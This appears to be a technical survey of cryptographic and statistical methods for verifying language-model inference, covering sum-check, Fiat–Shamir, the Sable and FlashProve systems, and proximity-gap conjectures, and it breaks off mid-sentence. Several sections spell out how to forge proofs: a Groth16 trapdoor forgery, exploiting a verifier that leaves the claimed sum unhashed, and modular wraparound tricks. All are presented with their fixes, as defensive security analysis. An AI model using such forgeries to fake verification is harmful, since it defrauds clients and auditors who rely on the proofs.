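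The check is sound only if the client draws r after the provider has fixed C. A provider that knows r = (3, 2) in advance can return the rows (19, 22) and (45, 47). The second row is wrong, but it gives 45·3 + 47·2 = 229, the value the check expects, so the matrix passes.

### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check requires the client to hold the matrices A and B, which for a language model means holding the weights. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1990, reduces a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values to a claim about one of those values at a single point. The provider claims that H is the sum of a polynomial g over all 2ⁿ ways of setting its n variables to 0 or 1, where g has degree at most d in each variable.

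1. The provider sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. An honest g₁ is the sum of g over all settings of the other variables, with the first variable left as X.
2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. It then draws a random r₁ from F and sends it to the provider.
3. In each later round i, the provider sends gᵢ(X), in which the earlier variables have the values r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁ and the later ones are summed over. The verifier checks that gᵢ(0) + gᵢ(1) = gᵢ₋₁(rᵢ₋₁) and draws rᵢ.
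4. After round n, the verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) once and checks that it equals gₙ(rₙ).

The polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂, again modulo 257, has the values 0, 2, 3 and 6 at the four settings, so the true sum is 11. If the provider claims 12, it has to send something other than the honest first polynomial, 5X + 3, because that polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. It could send 6X + 3 instead, but it faces the same problem in the next round.

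| Round | Honest polynomial | Polynomial sent | Random point | Honest value | Value the provider must defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5X + 3 | 6X + 3 | 4 | 23 | 27 |
| 2 | 7X + 8 | 11X + 8 | 5 | 43 | 63 |

The verifier computes g(4, 5) = 43, compares it with 63 and rejects. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) explains that a provider that lies about the sum must also lie about the polynomials, and a random point almost always reveals the lie. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so the provider escapes detection in any one round with probability at most d/|F|. Over n rounds, the probability is at most nd/|F|. In the example this bound is 2/257, because the provider escapes only if one of the two random points is 0.

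Real systems need much larger fields. Solberg's system represents the model's numbers in a field with about 2³¹ elements, which is fast on ordinary hardware. With n = 30 and d = 3, the bound nd/|F| there would be about one in 24 million, which is far too weak. The verifier therefore draws its random points from an extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which lowers the bound to below 2⁻¹¹⁷.

To apply sum-check to a matrix, one represents it as a polynomial whose variables are the binary digits of the row and column numbers. The polynomial equals the matrix's entries when every variable is 0 or 1. An entry of AB is a sum over k of A(i, k)·B(k, j). For n = 4,096, k has 12 binary digits, so sum-check takes 12 rounds with polynomials of degree 2, and the rounds contribute an error of at most 24/|F|. At the end, the verifier needs one value of A's polynomial and one of B's. The Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum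 (GKR) protocol applies sum-check to each layer of a circuit in turn, reducing a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input.

Proof systems usually use lookup tables for steps that are not sums and products, such as softmax (which turns scores into probabilities). The designers list the valid input–output pairs in a table, and the provider proves that every pair in its trace appears there.

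### Committing to the polynomial

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating the polynomial once. For a language model, this polynomial encodes the weights and the trace, neither of which the client has. If the provider reported the value without proof, it could choose whichever value made the last check pass.

A polynomial commitment stops the provider from changing its polynomial after seeing the verifier's random points. Before the verifier draws those points, the provider publishes a short string that fixes the polynomial. It can later prove the polynomial's value at a given point without sending the polynomial. In OtterSec's example, it proves that the value at 7 is 42. The sum-check rounds are sound against any provider, but the commitment binds only a provider that cannot break the cryptography, so the combined protocol is called an argument rather than a proof.

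One family of commitments uses elliptic curves and often needs public parameters made from secret numbers. Another uses only hashes. In the second, the provider evaluates its polynomial at more points than are needed to determine it, which gives a Reed–Solomon codeword, and puts the values into a Merkle tree. The verifier opens some random positions to test whether the committed string is close to a codeword.

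### Replacing the verifier with a hash

The protocol still needs a live verifier to send random points, which is awkward for a client that wants to store a receipt or for a contract that must check one later. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing these random challenges with hashes. The provider hashes the statement and every message so far, then uses the result as the next challenge. Anyone with the finished receipt can recompute the hashes and run the same checks.

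The provider can now retry in private, changing a message and hashing again to get a new challenge until an attempt succeeds. This is called grinding. A live verifier would notice the failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, then t attempts succeed with probability up to about tε, so an error probability of one in a million might be adequate with a live verifier, but a laptop could find a successful attempt in seconds by grinding. Designers sometimes add a hash puzzle to make each retry require more computation, and Solberg's error figure of 2⁻¹⁰³ includes 30 bits from such a puzzle.

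Grinding is worse for some protocols than for others. Suppose a protocol has 100 rounds and a cheating provider passes each one with probability 1/2. Against a live verifier, it passes all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, it can grind each round separately, with about two attempts per round, and forge a proof with about 200 hashes. The interactive protocol must therefore stay sound even if the provider can return the verifier to an earlier point and receive a new challenge. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, calls this stronger property state-restoration soundness.

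With that property, the transform is secure in the random oracle model, which treats the hash as a truly random function that everyone can query but nobody can predict. Real hash functions are short public programs, so a security proof in this model is evidence that a real system is secure, but not quite a proof of it.

### The evidence behind a claim

A client that relies on a cryptographic receipt needs evidence of five kinds:

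- the proof string itself, tied to the right task and output
- authentic public parameters, including the verification key and the commitment to the weights
- a security theorem for the protocol, with its hardness assumptions
- an error calculation in bits for the parameters in use
- a circuit that encodes the intended relation, and a verifier program that follows the protocol

Only the proof string changes with each reply. Experts can check the rest once for the whole system, but a mistake there affects every receipt. Sun and colleagues assessed five families of mechanisms and rated one as fully supporting receipt soundness, but only for the relation proved. They also note that a zero-knowledge proof can establish soundness for a sorting task without providing the complete decision history that may be needed in a later dispute.

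All four of the shared items have failed in practice or in theory.

### Setups with a trapdoor

Groth16 is a widely used proof system whose proofs take only 128 bytes. Its verification key contains four points on elliptic curves, α, β, γ and δ, which somebody has to generate from secret random numbers. The verifier combines the public statement into a point V. The proof is three points A, B and C, and the verifier accepts if

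e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(V, γ) · e(C, δ).

Here e is a pairing, a function with the property that e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)ᵃᵇ.

Anyone who knows the secret numbers can satisfy this equation for any statement, true or false. They set A = α and B = β, which are public, so the first two terms match. They then need e(V, γ) · e(C, δ) to equal 1. If γ is g times a fixed base point and δ is d times the same point, they can do this by setting C = −(g/d)·V. The verifier cannot distinguish this forgery from an honest proof, or tell from the key whether its creator destroyed g and d.

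The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people each mix in their own secret. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that the result is secure as long as at least one participant is honest and destroys their secret. A client therefore has reason to trust the key if they took part or trust someone who did, but not if the provider ran the setup alone.

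zkSecurity reports two services, Veil and Foom, whose developers left out the last stage of the ceremony altogether. The software starts with γ and δ as the same point and expects the ceremony to change δ. Since nobody did this, g/d was 1, and anyone could forge a proof with C = −V. An attacker made 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether and emptied Veil. Friendly hackers got to Foom first and took out about $1.4 million for safekeeping. The fault was visible in the public keys the whole time. zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, and now wants to review deployment scripts as well as code.

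Hash-based systems avoid this danger because their parameters contain no secret. They depend on the hash function and on claims about error-correcting codes, both of which came under attack in 2025.

### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

Theorists had known for decades that a protocol can be secure in the random oracle model and insecure with every real hash function, but their examples were artificial. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke the Fiat–Shamir version of a GKR-based protocol, as Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) recounts. According to Fenzi, the attack works against a class of natural, deployed protocols with any concrete hash function.

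The attack resembles the matrix example in which the provider knew r in advance. GKR first compares the claimed output with the real one at a random point. After the transform, that point is a hash. The attacker writes a circuit that computes this hash, so its output can differ from the claimed one but agree with it at the tested point. Changing the hash function does not help, because the attacker can build the new one into the circuit.

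Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls such situations still "highly contrived" and predicts no practical attacks, noting that dozens of papers since 1986 have found odd cases in which the transform fails. This is compatible with Fenzi's description of a natural protocol applied to a circuit that nobody would write by accident, so the danger depends on who writes the circuit. A provider has plenty of room for this trick in a marketplace that accepts proofs about programs the provider wrote, but little when a client asks for a reply from a published model with a fixed architecture.

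Fenzi's own result, from August 2026, makes the second case more pressing. Many modern systems automatically convert a program into the equations to be proved. Fenzi shows that if the conversion is expressive enough, an adversary who controls the program can break soundness, and that variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. The paper also proves that deriving the first challenge from a hash of the generated equations, instead of a hash of the program, makes the system as sound as it would be for equations that no program generated.

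Another response is to avoid random oracles. In *Plonk Without Random Oracles*, Fuchsbauer and Sefranek (2026) analyse Plonk, another widely used system, under a narrower assumption about its hash function, roughly that nobody can find a non-zero polynomial that vanishes at the point the hash selects for it. For a common type of commitment, they show that this assumption follows from collision resistance if attackers use the elliptic curve only through its standard operations, so the proof idealizes the curve instead of the hash.

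### Security bits that rested on conjectures

The error calculation for hash-based systems must account for the test that a committed string is close to a codeword. The strength of this test depends on the rate ρ and the proximity parameter δ (unrelated to the δ in Groth16). The rate is the length of the message divided by the length of its encoding, so ρ = 1/2 means that encoding doubles the length. The proximity parameter is the fraction of positions in which a string must differ from every codeword before the test counts it as far away. Such a string passes one random query with probability at most about 1 − δ, and q queries with probability at most about (1 − δ)^q. A larger δ therefore reduces the number of queries needed, which shortens the proof.

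A system commits to many strings at once, and testing each separately would take too much computation, so the verifier tests a random combination. This is safe only if mixing a bad string with others cannot make it good. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the required property, a proximity gap: if enough combinations f + z·g are within distance δ of the code, then f and g are both close to it. According to *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025), mathematicians have proved this for δ up to the Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ, where ρ is the code's rate. Many projects assumed that it holds almost up to 1 − ρ.

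At ρ = 1/2, the proven limit is about 0.29, and the optimistic assumption raises it to 0.5. Under that assumption each query halves a cheating prover's chance of passing, so 100 queries give 100 bits of security, compared with 50 bits at the proven limit, where each query multiplies the chance by 0.71.

In November 2025, several groups showed within a week that the optimistic assumption is false. Crites and Stewart (2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*) disproved three such conjectures, which underpin the security and efficiency of several families of proof systems, and proposed slightly weaker replacements. They also showed that proving such a replacement with a small enough error would yield new results on list decoding, the problem of how many errors a message can suffer before the receiver can no longer narrow it down to a short list (zkSecurity, *Proximity Gaps*). That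 problem has been open for a long time, so the replacements may be hard to settle.

The practical damage is moderate. zkSecurity estimates that a system can move its parameters just outside the refuted region by making proofs 2–3% longer, though it would still rely on a conjecture. Moving to parameters with a full mathematical proof roughly doubles the proof's size and the verifier's time, as the query counts suggest, and hardly affects the prover. Kadianakis warns that systems that keep their old parameters might have 80 bits of security instead of an advertised 100, in which case an attack would take about a millionth of the advertised work.

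Kadianakis plans for Ethereum to count only the security that mathematicians have proved. The targets are 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026, with proofs of at most 600 kibibytes, and 128 bits by the end of the year, with proofs of at most 300 kibibytes. The security and size targets conflict because more security usually means longer proofs. The plan also covers recursion, in which one proof certifies that a verifier accepted another. Development teams use recursion to combine many circuits, each with its own connecting code, and the connections need their own soundness argument. In February, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) followed up in *zkEVM Security Sprint* with detailed requirements for the documents in which teams must describe these designs.

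The remaining conjectures were still open on August 20, 2026, when the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced a public contest to narrow the gap. Participants direct AI agents at one fixed instance, koalaIRS12, and try to prove more bits of security for it, up to 128. Lean checks every submission, and each accepted proof raises the public record. The instance comes from *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026), which surveys the questions behind the foundation's prize for proving or disproving the conjectures. The foundation says that nearly all hash-based systems in production rely on results of this kind, and that these systems fully reach their 128-bit target only if the conjectures hold.

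### Circuits that allow too much

Even if the theorem and the error calculation are both right, the circuit may encode the wrong relation. A typical mistake is a missing equation, which lets the provider choose a value that the circuit should have determined. Programmers call such a circuit under-constrained.

zkSecurity describes a bug from 2019 in circomlib, a popular library of circuits. One line used the symbol `=`, which assigns a value, instead of `<==`, which assigns the value and also adds the equation that enforces it. An honest prover behaves identically in both cases. A dishonest one could have used the gap to drain Tornado Cash, a service that mixed cryptocurrency payments.

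Code4rena (2025) reported a similar bug in code for SP1, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs. The code was supposed to check that a number lies within a certain range. The prover had to split the number into a high part and a low part, and the code checked that each part was small enough, but not that the two parts recombined into the original number. A prover could therefore supply two small parts and have any number accepted. The fix is to also check that value = high · 2²⁴ + low.

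Neural networks pose an additional risk because their arithmetic is over the integers, while the proof's arithmetic wraps around at p. Modulo 257, for example, 200 + 100 = 43. If an equation can hold modulo p without holding over the integers, the provider can change the computation and still pass verification. Solberg points out that a dot product in a language model can reach 2²⁹ and the denominator of a softmax 2³⁰, which leaves little room below a p of about 2³¹. Solberg therefore proves bounds ensuring that each equation holds over the integers whenever it holds modulo p.

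Wraparound can also defeat lookup checks. A common method represents each value v that the provider looks up as a fraction 1/(a − v), for a random a, and compares the sum of these fractions with a sum over the table. A value outside the table normally makes the sums differ, but p copies of it contribute p/(a − v), which is zero modulo p, so the check misses them. A short computation could never contain that many copies, but Solberg counts about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 330 times p. The system therefore has to divide the lookups into batches of fewer than p.

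### Verifiers that forget to hash something

The verifier program can also be wrong. OtterSec found that the verifier programs in six systems, including Jolt, Nexus and Binius64, left part of the public claim out of the Fiat–Shamir hash. The provider could then see the challenges before choosing the claim.

To save space, many systems let the provider send only the slope of each polynomial, and the verifier calculates the constant from the claimed sum H. Suppose that, in the earlier sum-check example, the program does not hash H. The provider sends a slope of 6, and the hash returns the challenge 4. After seeing the challenge, the provider announces that H = 4, which makes the polynomial 6X − 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are −1 and 5, which add up to 4. At the challenge point it equals 23, the same as the honest polynomial 5X + 3. The provider can therefore pass every later check with honest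 messages, and the verifier accepts 4 as the sum when the true answer is 11.

In the real systems, the attacker has to solve a few equations at once, most of them linear. OtterSec used the method to "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. The developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026, changing a line or two of code in each.

OtterSec gives several reasons why six teams made the same mistake. Papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave the exact contents of the hash to the programmer. In a modular system, the developers of each part can assume that another part does the hashing. Every hash takes time, which tempts developers to leave out values that seem harmless. Tests mostly run an honest prover, and the flawed program works perfectly with an honest prover. Random changes to a proof almost never produce a forgery.

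Newer tools address some of this. Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore (2026), in *Introducing zkvmBlast*, run the same program through many proof systems and a reference simulator, then report any important disagreement. These disagreements can reveal false proofs that verify and valid programs that a system cannot prove. Machine-checked proofs give stronger assurance where they exist, but so far they tend to cover the protocol and not the code. Solberg notes that the developers of FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system for language models, proved their protocol sound in Lean but only tested the C++ and CUDA code that implements it.

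## What proofs of language-model inference establish and cost

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every step. To prove a model's reply, the prover must first build an exact integer version of the model, and the receipt applies to that version. In November 2026 two systems, Sable and FlashProve, did this for models of commercial size. Proving still takes tens of times as much computing as running the model, and the integer version loses some accuracy.

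### Why floating-point results vary

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, so sums are rounded and the total can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each activation. A graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums among many parallel units, and Solberg notes that the results change with the kernel (the program that does the multiplication), the shape of the batch and the order of summation. Two runs of one model on the same prompt can therefore give tokens slightly different scores. The model usually still picks the same token, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one it picks, and every later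 token depends on that choice.

The claim y = F(W, x, r) makes sense only if F gives a single output for each set of inputs. That output can depend on the order of floating-point additions. A provider could in principle fix the order of every addition, but current GPU kernels do not.

### Sable's integer model

Solberg's main example is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers. In the integer version, every weight is a whole number from −127 to 127, and the weights in a column share a power-of-two scale. Activations pass between layers as 24-bit integers. Before each matrix multiplication, the program rounds every row of activations to the same 8-bit range, using the smallest power-of-two scale at which the whole row fits.

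For example, suppose a row has the activations (1000, −301, 50) and a column has the weights (3, 2, −5). The smallest scale that fits is 8, so the row becomes (125, −38, 6). The product with the weights is 375 − 76 − 30 = 269, and multiplying by the scale gives 2,152. The exact answer is 2,148. This small rounding error is the same on every machine because a sum of integers does not depend on the order of the terms.

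One large activation forces a coarse scale on its whole row, so the conversion program first multiplies the activations by a random rotation matrix, which spreads large values over many positions. Converting the model takes under four minutes on one GPU.

For softmax, the program subtracts each attention score from the largest score in its row, then looks up the exponential in a table whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 1,024.

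The choice of each token also has to be exact. The client sends a random number, called a nonce, and the seed r is a hash of this nonce, the prompt, the weight commitment and the decoding settings. Suppose three tokens have integer sampling weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, which add up to 7,168. The program hashes the seed with the token's position to get a fraction, say 0.7, and computes 0.7 × 7,168 = 5,017.6. The second token covers the range from 4,096 to 6,144, so the program picks it. Anyone with the same seed and sampling weights would pick the same token.

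### Keeping values below the prime

Sable does its arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or 2,130,706,433. The wraparound problem from the previous section affects even a step as simple as rounding.

To prove that 101/8 rounds to 13, the provider shows that 101 + 4 − 8·13 = 1 lies between 0 and 7. But if the arithmetic is done modulo 257, the false answer 45 also passes, because 101 + 4 − 8·45 = −255, which equals 2 modulo 257. The proof must therefore also require the rounded value to lie between 0 and 31. Eight times any such value is less than 257, and only 13 then passes.

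Solberg adds a range check of this kind wherever a value could otherwise wrap around, and also proves that every step has exactly one valid output. The checks are easy to get wrong. One step multiplies a sum of squares by a power of two to bring it into a standard range. Its input needs a bound as well as its output. Otherwise a provider could pass off 32,767 as the scaled value, because 130,050 · 2¹⁴ equals p + 32,767. In a test, the verifier rejected a row forged by this kind of wraparound, and accepted the same proof once Solberg removed the bound.

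Computing softmax requires the largest score in each row. The provider identifies the position it claims has that score, and the proof confirms the score at that position. The provider then looks up the claimed maximum minus each score in an exponential table, which has entries only for values of zero or more. If another score exceeded the claimed maximum, the difference would be negative and the lookup would fail.

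### Proving one layer at a time

For 16,384 tokens, the trace contains about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. The GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the provider works through the model twice and holds at most one layer's trace at a time.

1. It runs the integer model over the prompt and the finished reply together, and commits to the trace of each layer.
2. It derives the random challenges by hashing, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform.
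3. Starting from the output, it recomputes each layer's trace and uses sum-check to turn a claim about that layer's output into claims about its input and weights.
4. At the first layer, the remaining claim concerns the embedding table, which converts the prompt's tokens into numbers. The provider then opens its commitments at the points where the claims ended.

The first step is much faster than generating the reply. A model generates tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it, but once the text exists, a GPU can process all the positions at once.

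### What the proof establishes

The public statement contains the weight commitment, the decoding settings, the prompt, the reply and the client's nonce. The proof shows that the committed weights produce exactly this reply from this prompt, using the seed derived from the nonce. It also shows that the reply ended at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. Without this condition, the first half of a valid reply would also pass verification, and a provider could save money by cutting replies short.

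Some inputs must not come from the provider. The client needs authentic copies of the weight commitment and the hash of the model's other constants, such as its lookup tables, since a provider that supplied the hash could choose the tables. Anyone can recompute both for an open model. The client must also convert its prompt into tokens itself and see the whole sequence, including any system prompt. If the start of the sequence is hidden, the proof doesn't show that the model ran on the input the client expected.

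Providers can still refuse to answer, so when the model samples its words, a dishonest provider could reject requests until a nonce leads to a reply it likes. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt.

### What Sable costs

On one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Solberg proved all 64 layers for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and for 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the integer model takes to compute the same tokens. At public rental prices, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, which implies the computation costs roughly 0.15 cents.

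The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core without the weights. A client that had the weights and the same GPU could recompute the reply in about two seconds and compare. Sable is therefore most useful to someone who lacks the hardware or needs evidence to show a third party.

The soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ includes 30 bits from a hash puzzle and relies on proven bounds for the error-correcting code, so the refuted conjectures do not affect it. This error applies to each attempt at a round. Ignoring hash collisions, Solberg's formula gives a provider that makes 2⁶⁰ attempts a success probability of at most about 2⁻⁴³, or one in nine trillion.

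Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one exposes a small random sample of the encoded weights. After T proofs, a client has seen an expected fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2²²) of the encoding. This reaches half after about 19,000 proofs, which is enough to recover every weight by linear algebra, so a company that served a secret model this way would eventually reveal it to clients. Solberg therefore describes the present system as one for open models and for auditors who can handle large proofs. A planned extra layer would prove that the verifier accepted, which would make the final proof shorter and could hide the weights.

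### How much accuracy the integer model loses

Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original in BF16, the usual 16-bit floating-point format. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the two models ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. The integer model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's. An ordinary 8-bit floating-point (FP8) version raised perplexity by only 0.7%, so 8-bit storage alone does not explain the integer model's increase.

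Solberg traced about a third of the gap to the 8-bit numbers used to compute attention scores. Using wider numbers would close that part of the gap but increase proving time by an estimated 30 to 68%. The source of the rest is unknown.

The effect on practical tasks appears smaller. Solberg also converted two Qwen3 models, and both stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A different first-choice token often leads to an equally good sentence. Most of the larger model's drop in score on GSM8K came from a change in its answer style.

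### FlashProve and secret weights

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve on November 2. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so a provider can use them without revealing its model's weights. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, so each token uses about 16 billion parameters.

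According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve's prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Before serving requests, the provider takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and the commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

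That ratio is not directly comparable with Sable's 41 to 50, because Solberg divided by the running time of Sable's integer engine. That engine processes prompts 2.7 times more slowly than a well-tuned FP8 engine, so dividing by the FP8 engine's running time would give a higher ratio.

The client in the opening example wanted a reply from Llama-3.1-405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. FlashProve does not support such models (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). If it did, the same GPU would prove only about four tokens per second, assuming proving time grows in proportion to active parameters. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, reveals the model's architecture, and may leak information about the weights through how long a proof takes.

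FlashProve's proofs also establish less about a reply than Sable's do. By default, a proof establishes only one token, the one the integer model ranks highest after the given text. Solberg reports that an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than being ranked highest. FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

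Its formal evidence is stronger. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's soundness, completeness and zero knowledge in Lean, and wrote a slow Lean verifier that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Help Net Security reports that this verifier gave the same result as the fast C++ one on every test proof. The team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so people still have to compare them.

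### How far the cost has fallen

Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published *zkLLM* in 2024. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, focused on much smaller models in 2025. The table compares both with the 2026 systems.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | up to 13 billion parameters | under 15 minutes per proof | yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | about 22 seconds on a CPU | yes |
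| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, 16 billion active | 9 seconds on average per 1,024-token request | yes |

FlashProve's average comes from batches of 24 requests, and a whole batch takes nearly four minutes.

The rows differ in hardware and text length, so Solberg compares proving time per parameter and token, and finds that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM. Part of the saving comes from using smaller numbers. zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of roughly 250 bits, which leave room for any intermediate value but require several machine words per number. A 31-bit prime fits in one word but requires the range checks described above. The older systems also approximated functions such as softmax without fixing exactly which integer model the provider was serving.

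FlashProve's gain over some other recent work is even larger. Infobae cites Anthropic's report that the earlier system VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. That is about 5,700 times as long per token as FlashProve takes.

### Whether the proof concerns the right model

If a provider answers clients with a floating-point model but proves a claim about an integer model, the proof covers a different model from the one that produced the answers. Song makes this objection to zkLLM, zkGPT and FlashProve, and it also applies to Sable if the provider serves the floating-point original. The two models' outputs diverge over long replies and differ when candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. When that happens, an honest provider cannot produce a proof for the reply it sent.

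In FlashProve's tests, the integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every position. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when the researchers compared 192 stored floating-point replies with the integer model's first choices, none matched at every position. A client who treated a missing proof as a sign of cheating would have wrongly accused an honest provider in all 192 cases.

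Loosening the test lets honest replies through, but it also lets a dishonest provider choose among several tokens at each position. Song notes that whether a proof fails depends on the hidden activations, so a client of a secret model can learn something about those activations by sending enough requests and recording the failures.

Solberg proposes that the provider serve the integer model itself. Task T then specifies that model, and the reply and the proof come from the same function, so no approximate matching is needed. The claim does not involve the original BF16 model, and the provider has to tell clients how accurate the integer version is.

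To test whether this is practical, Solberg wrote an engine that serves the integer model exactly. With one request at a time, it generated 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for an FP8 version of the model and 21.0 for BF16. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the FP8 speed. Prompt processing was the slow part, and over the whole job the engine delivered 213 tokens per second, compared with 366 for FP8.

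This answers the objection as far as soundness is concerned, but with lower speed and some loss of accuracy. Many providers already accept a loss of accuracy when they serve 8-bit models, though Sable's loss appears larger, judging by the perplexity figures. Instead of relying on the provider's accuracy report, a client can run its own benchmark through the service and ask for a proof with each answer. The proofs tie the score to the committed weights and prevent the provider from using a better model for the test. Anthropic describes a similar use for FlashProve, in which outside evaluators confirm that the model they examined is the one offered to the public.

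Providers that will not give up floating-point arithmetic need another method. Song's own system keeps the serving software unchanged and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct within a rounding tolerance. This gives a different guarantee because the verifier no longer checks every step.

### Proving a score

If a model replies that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a proof that the model produced that reply is valid even though the reply is false.

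A client who cares whether the reply is true or useful might use a second model to evaluate it. Developers already train other models with reward models, which score responses to prompts. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which workers submit responses, a provider scores them with a reward model, and a settlement service pays according to the scores. The provider could save money by using a cheaper reward model, or could assign one response's score to another.

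Liao and colleagues prove that the score is the output of a committed reward model. On models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens, making a complete receipt took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking one took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. Here too the proof covers a version of the model that uses exact arithmetic. When comparing two responses, that version preferred the same one as the original model in 93.5% to 99% of cases.

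Much of the design ties the score to its job. For comparison, Liao and colleagues wrapped an ordinary inference proof for checking on a blockchain, then swapped details such as the request it belonged to. The proof remained valid under all six kinds of substitution they tried. Their own receipt includes these details in its acceptance rule, and the auditor's check rejected every substitution. A payment contract can check a shorter version for about 217,000 gas, but that version covers only some of the details, so the contract also needs the auditor's decision.

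The proof doesn't cover tokenization or the embedding lookup, which turn the text into numbers, so a client has to prepare or recompute that input to know that the score belongs to its own text. Liao and colleagues also don't claim that the reward model is well trained or unbiased. A worker who finds a phrase that the model overrates can add it to every response and collect payment using valid proofs of the inflated scores.

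## Statistical acceptance of a model's computation

A cryptographic proof of a model's reply takes tens of times as much computing as the reply, and it applies only to an integer version of the model. With statistical tests, the provider keeps its ordinary floating-point software and does little or no extra work, and the client gets a measured error rate. That rate holds for the tasks and kinds of cheating that were tested, and a provider that cheats in some other way may pass far more often.

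### The parts of a statistical claim

A complete statistical claim has a bound α on false rejection, a bound β on false acceptance, a distribution of tasks and a distribution of cheats. For a task T drawn from the first distribution:

- an honest provider's output and receipt satisfy Pr[Verify(T, y, π) = 0] ≤ α
- a cheating provider drawn from the second distribution satisfies Pr[Verify(T, y, π) = 1 and ψ_T(y) = 0] ≤ β

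The cryptographic definition needs neither distribution, because it covers every task and every efficient adversary.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats verification as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider followed the agreed model, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed, so any difference from the verifier's own computation is harmless rounding. The alternative is that the provider deviated from this specification. The verifier computes a statistic S that grows with the difference, and rejects the null hypothesis when S exceeds a threshold τ.

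To choose the threshold τ, the verifier runs the genuine model many times on trusted hardware. If 1% of these honest runs have S above 0.8, then τ = 0.8 gives a false-rejection rate of α = 1%. The verifier must choose S and τ before looking at the provider's outputs. A verifier who tries 20 independent statistics, each with a false-rejection rate of 5%, has a 64% chance of rejecting an honest provider on at least one of them.

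Honest runs give no information about β. The probability of catching a cheat, called the test's power (1 − β), depends on how the provider cheats. A test with α = 5% might catch a different model 99% of the time and a lightly quantized one 6% of the time, hardly more often than it flags an honest provider. A soundness claim therefore also needs experiments in which the provider cheats.

### What zero failures can establish

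Suppose a researcher makes n independent cheating attempts and the verifier rejects them all. If the true false-acceptance rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the p at which that probability falls to 5%:

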